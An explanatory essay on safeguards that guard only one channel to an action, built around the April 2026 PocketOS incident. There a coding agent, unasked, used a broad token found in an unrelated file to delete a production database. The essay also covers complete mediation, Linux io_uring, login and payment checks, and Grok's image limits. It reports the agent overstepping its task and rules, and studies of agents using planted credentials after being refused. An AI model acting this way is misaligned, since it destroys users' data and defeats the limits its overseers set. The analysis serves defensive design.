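# AI safeguards tied to input channels, and the other routes to the same action

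## One deleted database and the terms needed to describe it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which read or change things outside the model, such as files, databases, mailboxes and payment systems. Companies that deploy agents put safeguards around them. Some safeguards check how a request arrives, meaning which account sent it, which app or address received it, or what wording it used. Others check the action itself, such as a deletion or a payment, however the request arrived. This difference was central to the deletion of a database at a small software company in April 2026, and the case introduces most of the terms needed to discuss the subject.

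### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database, the live one containing real customers' data, on Railway, a company that hosts applications and data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the database's deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS and Railway each published an account, and the two agree on the event but differ on the tokens and the backups.

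Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote his account the next day. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a coding agent doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. It ran into a mismatch in credentials, the passwords, tokens or keys that a service accepts as proof of permission. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is Railway's unit of storage. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent deleted the volume with one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The volume held the production database, and the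 backups attached to the volume disappeared with it. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. Crane reports that the next day, a Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. He spent the day helping those businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

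Mahmoud Abdelwahab, whom Crane identifies as Railway's head of solutions, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He quotes the same command and explains that it worked because the token was valid, so the API treated the request like one from any deployment script. He also adds a fact missing from Crane's post. When a customer deleted a volume from the dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects, the company held the data for 48 hours and the customer could undo the deletion, but a deletion through the API ran immediately and could not be undone.

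Railway had recovered the data by the time Abdelwahab wrote. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduced Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery. Railway also changed the API so that deletions made through it are delayed by 48 hours too, and announced the change to customers in *Changelog #0288*.

Accounts of the backups differ. Crane, relying on Railway's documentation, wrote that the company stored them inside the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says that the old API path deleted the backups in a cascade, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters whether or not a customer has set up backups. In either case, PocketOS could not get a recent copy without Railway's help. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan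 and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares the case with two other deletions, by a Replit agent in July 2025 and by a coding agent at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. According to the paper, the agent's instructions did not stop it in any of the three cases, and the data survived because of a layer the agent could not reach.

### Channels, routes and effects

The agent's actions at PocketOS had parts that recur in almost every incident of this kind. The agent made a tool call, which is a structured request by the model to run a function, in this case a shell command. The command sent a web request to an endpoint, an address where a service accepts requests from programs. The request included a credential, the token from the unrelated file. Railway's software then ran the operation named in the request, `volumeDelete`, which deleted the data.

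The last of these is the effect, meaning the change in the world that matters, such as data deleted, money moved or a secret disclosed. The route is everything from the request to the effect, including the tools and credentials used. The channel is only the place or form in which a request arrives: an account, an app, an endpoint or a wording. The dashboard and the API endpoint were different channels to the deletion.

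Railway's *Public API* documentation describes the API as the same one that powers the dashboard, but the two channels used different operations to delete a volume. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked on Railway's forum what the company would do about the incident. A reply in the company's name explained that dashboard deletions had a grace period, while the agent's request had called an operation that deleted the volume without one.

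This gives the two definitions on which the rest depends:

- A channel-tied control is a safeguard that applies only to requests arriving through a particular channel.
- An action-tied control is a safeguard placed where the effect happens, so that it applies whatever route led there.

Railway's 48-hour delay was channel-tied before the incident and action-tied afterward, at least for deleting volumes. Its length and purpose stayed the same, so it is easy to mistake one kind for the other. Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, had presented the grace period simply as what customers get when they delete things on Railway. A customer reading that would reasonably have assumed the delay applied to every deletion, when it applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

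Railway's current product has examples of channel-tied safeguards that are harder to spot. Railway documents a command, `railway volume files delete`, that refuses to run when an AI agent invokes it and that a human must run instead. The same command-line program includes an interactive file browser that can also delete files, but Railway documents the refusal only for the first command. If the browser lacks this check, an agent could still use it to delete files.

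A safeguard can cover every app and still be tied to a channel, because an account is also a channel. Railway's *Access groups* feature limits which projects a team member can reach, whether that person signs in through the dashboard, the API, the command line, or the server through which outside agents connect. However, a workspace token (a credential for a team's whole workspace) authenticates as the workspace, not as a person, so Railway has no group membership to check and the token can reach every project. Railway discloses this and tells customers to treat such a token as equivalent to an administrator.

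### Coverage

The same point has a simple form in set notation. Fix an effect, say the deletion of a volume. Let *R* be the set of all routes that lead to it, and let *K* be the set of routes that a control checks. The control governs the effect only if *K* contains all of *R*:

R ⊆ K

Coverage is the share of the routes to the effect that the control checks:

coverage = |R ∩ K| / |R|

Counting only the two routes involved in this story, Railway had *R* = {dashboard, API} and *K* = {dashboard} in early April 2026, so coverage was one half. When Railway added the delay to the API operation as well, *K* became {dashboard, API} and coverage rose to one.

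Suppose a control checks *k* of the *n* routes to an effect, and someone adds a route, such as a new command-line tool, a connector for agents, or a token left where a program can read it. If the new route does not go through the checkpoint, coverage falls from *k*/*n* to *k*/(*n* + 1). A control that checked four routes out of four now checks four out of five, even though its code is the same and its tests still pass. The team that maintains it may never hear about the fifth route. If the new route does go through the checkpoint, *K* grows along with *R* and coverage becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), so a control that was complete stays complete.

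A channel-tied control checks the routes that pass through some channel *c*. It has full coverage as long as *c* is the only way in, and loses it when a second opens. If customers could have deleted volumes only from the dashboard, the old delay would have been enough. An action-tied control checks the routes that pass through some point *p* close to the effect. If the effect cannot happen without passing through *p*, then *R* ⊆ *K* holds for today's routes and any added later. Computer security has long called this complete mediation, the rule that every access to every protected thing goes through a check.

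In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, an August 2026 complaint on Railway's forum, alfer-svg (2026) described trying to delete a leftover volume through the API, the dashboard's built-in agent, and the command line. Each reported success, but the volume was still there each time. Railway's support bot answered that one of the attempts had worked and that the volume was inside its 48-hour window, which no member of staff could shorten. All three routes were subject to the same delay. The complaint also shows a drawback of an action-tied control, because the delay applied to a user who owned the volume and wanted it gone just as it would have to a runaway agent. To the user, the delay looked so much like a fault that they tried six things and then asked for help.

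The coverage figure depends on how finely one divides the routes. If API requests with an account token and API requests with a project token count as separate routes, Railway's coverage in early April was a third instead of a half. The test *R* ⊆ *K* has the same result under either count, so it is safer to rely on. The coverage figure also weights all routes equally, though one may carry nearly all the traffic or be the only one an agent is likely to use. Meeting the condition *R* ⊆ *K* is necessary but not sufficient, because a control can check every route and still let the wrong request through. For instance, a 48-hour delay doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion until the third day.

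The most important caution in practice concerns the choice of effect, because the effect determines *R*. On 7 May 2026, after Railway had changed the API, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported having accidentally replaced a production volume. The person replying said that if the user had deleted the old volume, there was a 48-hour grace period and an email with a restoration link, but if the user had wiped it, there was "no path forward". The thread does not show whether this person worked for Railway. As of December 2026, Railway's *Backups* documentation still lists the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. So if the effect is "a volume is deleted", the delay appears to cover every route anyone has described. If the effect is "a customer's data is gone", which is surely what customers care about, wiping belongs to *R* but, according to this reply,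 not to *K*, so the delay again covers only two routes in three.

### Three faults and the fixes for them

PocketOS lost its data through a combination of faults, and commentary on the incident tended to pick one and argue from it. There were three:

- One route to the deletion lacked the delay that another route had.
- The token carried far more permission than its purpose needed.
- The agent acted beyond its task.

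PocketOS would probably have avoided most of the damage if any one of these faults had been absent. But the faults are separate, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

The missing delay is the easiest to isolate, because it had already affected another customer. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reported a database that would not start because two volumes were mounted in the same place. The user, an owner with the right to delete volumes, used the same `volumeDelete` operation to remove one and picked the wrong one by mistake. The post mentions no agent or stray token. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions in the dashboard and that the API bypassed it. Railway had already documented that API deletions were permanent. A 14 April copy of its *Manage Volumes with the Public API*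 page warned that the operation "will permanently delete the volume and all its data".

That case also bears on the dispute over the right fix. Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. A writer at The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, objected that most cloud providers offer no such confirmation in their APIs, since a caller with the proper credentials presumably means the action. The writer argued that the correct protection is a key with narrow permissions that its owner keeps safe. This is sound advice about keys, but it does not help antjanlaban, who had proper credentials, meant to delete a volume, and needed a way to undo the deletion. Railway's delay suits that case better than a narrow key would, and unlike a confirmation step, it does not make automated scripts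 wait for a person.

Neither company's account of the token is quite right, because Railway let customers limit where a token could act but not what it could do there. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, that this one had account-wide access, the broadest level, and that Railway's token page had not made the choice obvious. Railway did offer tokens for a single workspace or a single environment within a project, and one confined to staging would have failed against the production volume. But PocketOS wanted to manage domains, presumably for its live service, and no token covered only domains. When the writer at The Daily WTF went through the steps to create a token, the narrowest kind on offer could still do anything within its environment, so a production token made for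 domain settings could also delete production volumes.

This was still true at the end of 2026. Railway's API documentation describes tokens scoped to an account, workspace or environment. Its *Scopes & User Consent* page, which covers apps that act for a user, adds levels such as viewer and member for the workspaces and projects the user selects. The viewer level separates viewing from making changes, but none of these levels separates changing a domain from deleting a database. Tokens limited to a task would do so, but they raise other difficulties.

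PocketOS was also partly responsible for this fault. Someone there left a live token in a file the agent could read, which would have been unwise even if the token had only given access to domains.

The third fault is the hardest to say anything firm about. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as a confession. The Daily WTF rightly objects that a language model asked to explain itself generates a plausible answer from the text in its context, which here included the rules. The reply is therefore good evidence that the rules were in the context, but very weak evidence of why the agent sent the request.

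One of those rules, as the agent quoted it, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands", git being the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, which the rule, read literally, did not cover. A person would probably see that the spirit of the rule extended to deleting a database, and the agent made that connection in its own reply, but only after the deletion. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines the case from an insurer's side, reaches the compatible conclusion that instructions to stay away from production reportedly existed, but no technical control enforced them at either the token or the backups.

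Kaya and colleagues partly measured how often agents do this. They ran small open-weight models against databases where the agent had restricted permissions, and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Qwen3.5-9B found the credential in 70 trials and used it in 20, while Gemma-4-12B found it in 34 and used it in 4. Agents used it in only 24 of all 4,032 trials with restricted permissions. Most of these uses were attempts to change a table's structure, which the agents' own permissions did not allow, and most came after a refusal. The PocketOS agent similarly met an obstacle, searched, and used a stronger credential. These rates should not be carried over to Claude Opus 4.6, because the tested models were far weaker and the researchers made this count after seeing their data.

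Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt reported agent incidents as offline tests, each with a matched control that lacked only the hazard reported as the cause, such as a test suite connected to the live database. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Removing the hazard can therefore greatly reduce this kind of harm without changing the agent's judgement, but someone has to find the hazard first, which at PocketOS would have meant finding the token.

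With the faults apart, it is possible to set the fixes against them:

| Change | Missing delay | Overbroad token | Agent beyond its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay on API deletions (Railway, made) | Fixes it for deleting a volume, apparently not for wiping one | No effect | Does not prevent it, but makes this one result reversible |
| Delay on deleting the backups (Railway, made) | Fixes it for the backups of a deleted volume | No effect | As above |
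| Narrower token (available in part) | No effect | Limits where the token works, but not which operations it can run there | Blocks the action where the token lacks permission |
| Confirmation outside the agent's reach (Crane's proposal) | Prevents some deletions, restores none | No effect | Stops the deletion if the person approving it notices |
| Written guidance to agents (Railway, made) | No effect | Helps if the agent follows it | Helps if the agent follows it |

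The guidance in the last row is a page for AI agents that Railway had published by August 2026. In it, Railway tells agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job and never to write a token into source code. The advice is sensible, but an agent can read it and then do something else, which was also true of the rules Cursor's agent already had at PocketOS.

Railway's main fix was the delay, which was probably the best single change the company could have made because it works the same way for a careless owner, a faulty script and an agent with a stolen key. But the delay only protects volumes from deletion, and an account-wide token like the one in PocketOS's file can still perform any operation its owner can. Railway's changes also could not affect how Cursor's agent behaves when it meets an obstacle. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made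 a public statement about their part in the incident.

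## Checking every route: the principle and its history

Railway's repair gave API deletions the 48-hour delay that dashboard deletions already had. Researchers worked out the general rule behind that repair in the early 1970s, for computers that many people shared. Designers have had to relearn it many times since, usually after someone added a new route to something an older control protected.

### The reference monitor

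In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time, some of them writing their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a panel of specialists thought this would take. The usual defense until then had been a barrier around the whole system and its users. The Air Force protected the building and the communication lines, and cleared every user for the most secret material on the machine. This works against outsiders, but it doesn't stop a malicious user with a legitimate account from writing a program that changes the operating system and switches off its controls.

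The panel therefore wanted a check inside the machine, at the point where a program refers to data. Anderson called this a reference monitor. It compares every reference that a program makes to data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. The list can take the form of a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations (such as read or write) in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

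- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

"Always invoked" is the condition *R* ⊆ *K* from the previous section, where *R* is the set of routes to an effect and *K* is the set of routes the control checks. The monitor must be tamperproof to keep this condition true, because a program that can tamper with it can remove its own route from *K*. The monitor must also be small enough to examine, because otherwise nobody can show that *K* contains every route.

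Anderson held that if designers suspend the check for certain programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small. The study applied this to GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program that needed to read or write a file called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system was far too big to serve as the monitor itself, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

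In the same study, Anderson was less worried about a system that only answered queries. He thought one could be made secure on a similar Honeywell machine, provided that it checked every reference to the database and users could not run their own programs. (Someone could still plant a hidden way around the controls while building the software, so the Air Force would have to trust everyone who worked on it.) A control tied to the channel is good enough in this case because the channel is the only way in. It is no longer enough when users can write programs, because they can construct routes that nobody listed. An AI agent with access to a command line is like Anderson's programmers, while an agent limited to a few fixed database queries is closer to the query user.

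Anderson also doubted that attacking a system could show it was safe, because testers may find a flaw, but if they fail to get in, the system's security is still unknown. At the time of the study, no known team had failed. Tests of an agent's safeguards have the same limit. A hundred blocked attempts are evidence about the routes the testers tried, and confidence about the other routes has to come from the system's design.

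### Complete mediation

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned the requirement into a design rule they called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant it to apply also during startup, recovery from failure, shutdown and maintenance, which are easy to forget because people who design a permission system tend to picture it in ordinary use.

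The rule also requires permission checks to be up to date. Checking permission is slow, so programmers like to do it once and store the result. Saltzer and Schroeder advised being skeptical of this shortcut because permissions may have changed since the check. If a file server last checks an employee's permissions at nine and the company dismisses her at noon, she can still read the files, even though every route to them includes a check.

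They also pointed out that determining whether a user can reach a file requires checking the user's permissions for the file, then whether the user can change those permissions, then whether the user can change who may change them, and so on. A route to a control is therefore an indirect route to whatever the control protects. At PocketOS, the agent's ability to read a file containing a stronger credential mattered more than the permissions it was meant to have.

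Saltzer and Schroeder noted that complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A token left in a file cannot provide this. In the PocketOS case, Railway's API accepted a valid token and could not detect that an agent was using it.

These gaps last because ordinary use does not reveal them. Customers who always delete volumes from a dashboard will never notice that the API deletes them without a delay. People complain quickly when a control wrongly refuses them, but they can go years without noticing that a control is missing.

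### Four names for the same family of mistakes

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalog of mistakes in software and hardware design. Four of its entries describe violations of complete mediation.

The most general entry is MITRE's *CWE-638*, which covers products that do not check permission each time someone uses a resource. It mainly addresses products that rely on an earlier permission check, for example by letting a user keep access after losing the right to it. *CWE-424*, which sits below it in the hierarchy, covers products that do not sufficiently protect every path to a restricted function. The catalog's example is a document-sharing tool that hid certain folders from its listings but still sent files from them to anyone who requested those files directly.

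The remaining two are narrower. MITRE's *CWE-288* describes a product that requires authentication on one path but not on another. MITRE's *CWE-420* describes a product that protects its main channel better than an alternate one. Both list the same real case, a product that locked people out for guessing passwords in its graphical interface but not in its API.

Railway's missing delay fits CWE-420 best. The API required a credential, so nobody bypassed authentication, but API deletions lacked a protection that dashboard deletions had. The fit is imperfect because the catalog is about security and a grace period mostly protects people from mistakes, but the fault has the same structure. CWE-420 has been in the catalog since 2006.

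The entries differ in their advice. For CWE-420, MITRE recommends finding all the alternate channels and giving each the same protection as the main one. For CWE-288, MITRE recommends sending all access through a single choke point and checking there. Both approaches give full coverage at first, but gaps may appear as channels are added. If each channel has its own copy of the check, whoever adds a channel must remember to add a copy. With a choke point, a new channel gets the check automatically unless someone builds around it.

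The catalog's example uses the weaker kind of repair. A chip has a protected register, a small store of data, at one address and a copy at a second address that the check does not cover. The corrected code adds the second address to the check. That is right for this chip, but if a later version adds a third address, the designers will have to correct the code again.

For CWE-424, MITRE advises several layers of protection, which in effect concedes that designers may not find every path. This is probably the most realistic advice for a large system, but designers who follow it give up the main attraction of complete mediation, the assurance that no unchecked path exists.

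### Linux: the filter and the object

Linux, the operating system on most servers, has both kinds of control, and a single new feature tested both. A Linux program cannot open a file or use the network by itself. It must request these actions from the kernel, the core of the operating system. For most of Linux's history, programs did this through system calls, which are numbered requests with a few arguments.

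One way to restrict a program is to filter its system calls. Linux does this with seccomp, which permits or refuses each call according to its number and arguments. Docker, a widely used tool for running programs in isolated containers, relies on seccomp. Another way is to put the check deeper in the kernel, at the point where the kernel is about to open a particular file or connect to a particular address. In Linux, add-ons called security modules can do this, including SELinux, Smack and AppArmor.

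Seccomp and security modules can both stop a program from opening a file, but seccomp is tied to the system call channel rather than to the action. It checks each request on its way in and can refuse all calls that open files, but it cannot follow a call's reference to the memory where the file's name is stored. A security module can base its decision on the actual file.

In 2019 Linux gained io_uring, a faster way for programs to request operations from the kernel. A program writes its requests into a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel. The kernel processes them and puts the results in a second queue. One system call can submit many requests, which saves time for a busy database or web server.

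Seccomp could not filter these requests. It could still check the system calls that set up and ran the queue, but the operations the program requested were in the queue, outside the calls' arguments. In *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions*, Axboe (2026), who created io_uring, agrees with the common complaint that the two do not work together, because seccomp's design assumes ordinary system calls. The only real option for anyone who depended on filtering was to forbid io_uring entirely. Seccomp was intact and its rules were unchanged. A filter that forbade network connections still refused every system call that opened one, but once io_uring supported connections, the program could request one through the queue.

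#### What happened to the deeper checks

The security modules fared much better, though they also had gaps. In a May 2021 discussion among kernel developers, Stefan Metzmacher pointed out that the network operations he had checked in io_uring already passed through the same security checks as the equivalent system calls. Opening a file did too, because both routes ended in the same function. Those checks covered a route that did not exist when their developers wrote them, which is the advantage of placing a check close to the effect.

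Asked why io_uring needed anything special, Briggs (2021), a kernel security engineer at Red Hat, replied that the queue bypassed the system call. Linux's audit log, which records what users do, prepared its records when a system call began and completed them when it ended. An operation that arrived through the queue had no such beginning or end. Paul Moore, who maintained the audit code, warned in the same discussion that this could be "a very serious blind spot". Hospitals, banks and government agencies are among the users who require this log.

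Some developers doubted that a separate record was worth having. If the log already recorded that a file was opened, a second entry would add only that the request came through io_uring, and the effect was the same. That is a good argument for a control that only allows or refuses actions. But an investigator also needs to know who caused the effect and how, and a check placed at the effect can miss information about the route.

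The other objection was that auditing would slow down io_uring, which was created for speed. Pavel Begunkov, another of its developers, counted about 14 processor instructions that auditing would add to each operation even with the log switched off. He said this could be reduced to 8, and that 4 would be acceptable. Even a few instructions matter because a server may perform millions of operations a second. Moore could find no way to reduce the overhead further. He feared that without an agreement, Linux distributors would have to choose between io_uring and auditing when they built their systems. Complete mediation slows every access, including the overwhelming majority that are harmless, and it often affects people who didn't want the check.

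That discussion was about patches that Moore (2021) had proposed a few days earlier in *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring*. Besides auditing, the patches added new checks for security modules, because io_uring allowed some things that the existing checks on files and connections did not address. For example, a program could submit a request under different credentials or have the kernel run a thread that watched the queue.

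#### A new operation without a check

The gap reopened in 2022, when developers added an io_uring operation that passes commands directly to a device, such as a storage drive, without the separate security check it needed. Luis Chamberlain, who had not written the operation, wrote the missing check. By the time Chamberlain (2022), in *[PATCH] lsm,io_uring*, discussed it with Moore in July, the new version of Linux was close to release. Moore thought it was too late for the security developers to influence the design much, and he was disappointed that io_uring's developers kept avoiding the subject of access control.

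Moore sent the check out for review in August and submitted it for Linux 6.0. The code in Moore (2022), in *[PATCH 0/3] LSM hooks for IORING_OP_URING_CMD* let administrators use SELinux to decide which programs could send such commands to which devices.

So a check near the effect covers a new route only if the route passes through it. Opening a file through the queue reused the existing function for opening files, so the old check still applied. The device commands were new code without a check. In the previous section's terms, the guarantee depends on the point *p* being unavoidable, and developers can make it avoidable by adding a route around it, without changing the code at *p*.

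Even after the kernel has a checkpoint, each security module still has to use it. In June 2026, Vargas (*Landlock*, 2026) discussed a gap in Landlock, a module that lets a program restrict itself. SELinux and Smack already used the kernel's check on device commands, but Landlock did not.

#### Repairing the filter

Linux's developers have also added a blunter control, which lets a security module decide whether a program may use io_uring at all. Moore (2025), in *[GIT PULL] lsm/lsm-pr-20250323*, submitted it for Linux 6.15. Casey Schaufler, the developer of Smack, had disliked the idea because he thought it would let io_uring's developers deflect responsibility for working safely with security modules. Moore (2025), in *[PATCH v3 2/2] lsm,io_uring*, replied that this was an additional control. Schaufler's worry is plausible, since a switch that closes a whole channel makes the detailed work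 behind it feel less urgent. But many programs never use io_uring, and they lose nothing when it is closed to them.

Linus Torvalds merged filters on individual requests on 10 February 2026, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.c*. The filters, submitted by Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, can allow one type of network connection and refuse another, for instance. They run after the kernel has copied the details of a request into its own memory, so the program cannot change those details once the filter has checked them. Child processes inherit the filters, and any filter added later can only tighten the restrictions.

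By then io_uring was almost seven years old. The repair adds a second filter for the second channel, which is also the kind of fix MITRE recommends for CWE-420. A container's existing seccomp rules do not automatically apply to the queue, so whoever maintains the container has to write another set and keep the two consistent.

### Sign-in: the second factor and the older mail programs

Linux's developers could change both the kernel's routes and its checks, but a company that runs an email service also has to support mail programs and office printers that other people made, some of them decades ago.

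The control in this case is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. During the 2010s, many organizations using Microsoft's email service turned it on for the web sign-in page. But the service also accepted connections from mail programs that used older protocols, or rules for fetching and sending messages. These programs typically sent a username and password with each connection, and the protocols had no step for requesting a second proof. Someone with a stolen password could therefore read the mailbox through an older protocol instead of the web page.

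In 2019, Microsoft announced that it would stop accepting passwords alone through most of these protocols the following year, but it postponed the change during the pandemic. It began switching off password-only access for its customers in October 2022 and largely finished in early 2023. Mail programs can still use the protocols, but they first have to get a token from Microsoft's central sign-in service, which can require the second factor. This service is the kind of choke point that MITRE recommends for CWE-288, and it applies the same check to new and old mail programs.

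Microsoft made an exception for the protocol that sends mail, because many printers, scanners and business applications use it and do not support anything newer. It has since postponed the end of that exception more than once. Closing an old route causes problems for the users who still depend on it, and they are often the least able to change.

The new arrangement also relies on the remembered result of an earlier check. Microsoft's service checks the second factor when it issues a token, and a standard access token then works for roughly an hour. Someone who steals the token can use it during that time without passing the check, unless the service can revoke it sooner. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about time still applies, even though every mail program now goes through the same check.

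### Payments: the chip, the code and the misled payer

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a copy of the stripe works as well as the card. A chip instead computes a new code for each purchase, using a secret key that stays inside it. Britain moved to chip cards and PINs in the mid-2000s, which made it much harder to use a counterfeit card in a British shop.

The check was at the shop terminal. A customer buying online or by telephone needed only the details printed on the card, so a thief who had those details did not need the chip. The industry calls this card-not-present fraud. Counterfeiters could also copy the stripe of a British card and use the copy in countries whose terminals did not yet read chips.

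The European Union's repair went further than extending the terminal's check to the web. Rules in force since September 2019 generally require two independent proofs of identity for electronic payments. For remote payments they add dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to the amount and the payee. The payer must be shown both, and if either changes, the code must stop working. The rules leave the technology open. One way to do it is for the payer's device to compute

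code = MAC(*k*; amount, payee, transaction number)

where *k* is a secret key and MAC is a message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly work out without the key. The bank computes the same function from the payment it has received and compares the results. Suppose someone approves €50 to a bookshop and malicious software on their computer changes the order to €5,000 for a stranger. The bank's result will not match, and it will refuse the payment.

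An ordinary sign-in code proves only that the right person is present. After that, anything that can act within the session can make payments. A dynamically linked code approves a single payment, which makes it one of the clearest examples outside computer science of a control tied to an action. However, the rules allow exemptions for small or low-risk payments and do not fully cover payments to businesses outside the European Economic Area.

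Fraudsters can also succeed when the check works perfectly. A caller claims to be from the bank's security department and tells a customer that their savings are at risk and must go to a "safe" account at once. The customer enters the payment, sees the correct amount and account number on the screen, and approves it. The code matches because nobody has altered the payment, but the customer is wrong about whose account it is and why the money should go there.

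The customer may also have to bear the loss. A bank must usually refund a payment the customer did not authorize, but it often does not have to refund one that a fraudster tricked the customer into approving.

A stronger code would not help these customers, so the newer measures address what the payer knows and who bears the loss. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account and warn of a mismatch before the payment goes out. This helps when the criminal has given a false name. It helps less when the caller has prepared the victim for the warning, or when the account belongs to an accomplice and the victim has typed the accomplice's real name. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims of such transfers, up to a limit. This gives banks a reason to look for payments they should question,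 though it does not itself stop a payment.

Anderson's study had already noted this limit. The reference monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, and it enforces whatever permissions an outside authority has granted. It does not check whether a user has been deceived. Programs can be misled in a similar way, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem.

For AI agents, the payment case is most relevant to Crane's proposal that a person should confirm destructive operations by text message or email. A confirmation tied to the exact operation and volume would stop an agent from getting approval for one deletion and carrying out another, but it would not show that the volume contains the production database. At PocketOS, where the agent was supposed to be working in staging, someone asked to approve deleting a volume with an unfamiliar identifier could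 easily have said yes.

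## Safeguards tied to accounts and apps

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs. Unlike Microsoft, which had to support mail programs written by others, xAI controlled every app and web page where people could request these pictures, because it also owned X, the social network where the pictures were spreading. Its first restrictions still covered only some of those apps and pages.

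### Grok in January 2026

The simplest method was to reply publicly to someone's photo on X, mention Grok's account and ask it to put the person in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture as a reply. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, recorded what the account posted over 24 hours. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, compared with an average of 79 on the five other leading websites for such material, according to Nolan (2026) in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*. Some of the pictures showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

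On 9 January Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the standalone Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription. Within X, according to TechSpot, the limit stopped free users only when they asked in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by holding a finger on a picture in X's phone app. Nolan's article, published that morning, was therefore wrong to conclude that the vast majority of users could no longer reach the feature, though the announcement naturally read that way.

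X's safety team announced a wider block on 14 January. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the team's statement that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would stop all users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear in places where such pictures are illegal, whether they used Grok's account or Grok elsewhere in X.

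Reporters soon tested the new rules. In *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*, WIRED described several tests, including its own, in which the standalone app and website still seemed able to produce "undress" images, although some users said they could no longer make them. The Guardian also ran tests, and Singh (2026) reports in *X’s Grok AI Tool Still Generates Sexualized Content Despite Promised Restrictions* that Grok still made explicit images and X still let people post them.

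| Date | Channel restricted | Channels left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Public replies to Grok's account on X, for users without a subscription | The same replies for subscribers; image editing on X's desktop site and in its phone app; the standalone app and website |
| 14 January 2026, block on editing | Grok's account on X, for all users | The standalone app and website, in tests over the next few days |
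| 14 January 2026, block by location | Grok's account and Grok elsewhere in X, where such images are illegal | Grok elsewhere in X, where they are legal; the standalone app and website, in the same tests |

The first restriction covered one of five routes, the public reply, and only for people who did not pay. The other four were the two ways of editing inside X, the standalone app and the website. Counting routes understates the restriction's effect, though, because Oh had found 6,700 images an hour in public replies, and each picture appeared directly under the victim's own post, where friends and strangers would see it. Restricting public replies probably spared some people public humiliation, even if the app could still produce the same picture.

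Whether a block on Grok's account works depends on what it is meant to prevent. It stops Grok from publishing a picture beneath somebody's photo, but anyone could still make the picture through another channel and post it by hand.

Like the restriction, Oh's method covered only posts by Grok's account, so her count would have dropped after 14 January even if every user had moved to the standalone app. Finding out whether people were making fewer such pictures would have required counting them where Grok made them, which only xAI could do.

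### A check where the images are made

xAI could also have put the safeguard there. Whichever button or app a person used, the request presumably went to an image model on servers that xAI controlled, and the picture had to leave those servers to reach anyone. A check at that point could compare the original photo with the finished one and hold back any picture in which a real person had lost their clothes. It would also cover any app that xAI added later. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert whom Nolan interviewed, objected to the subscription rule on similar grounds. He thought it placed no meaningful limit on the model itself.

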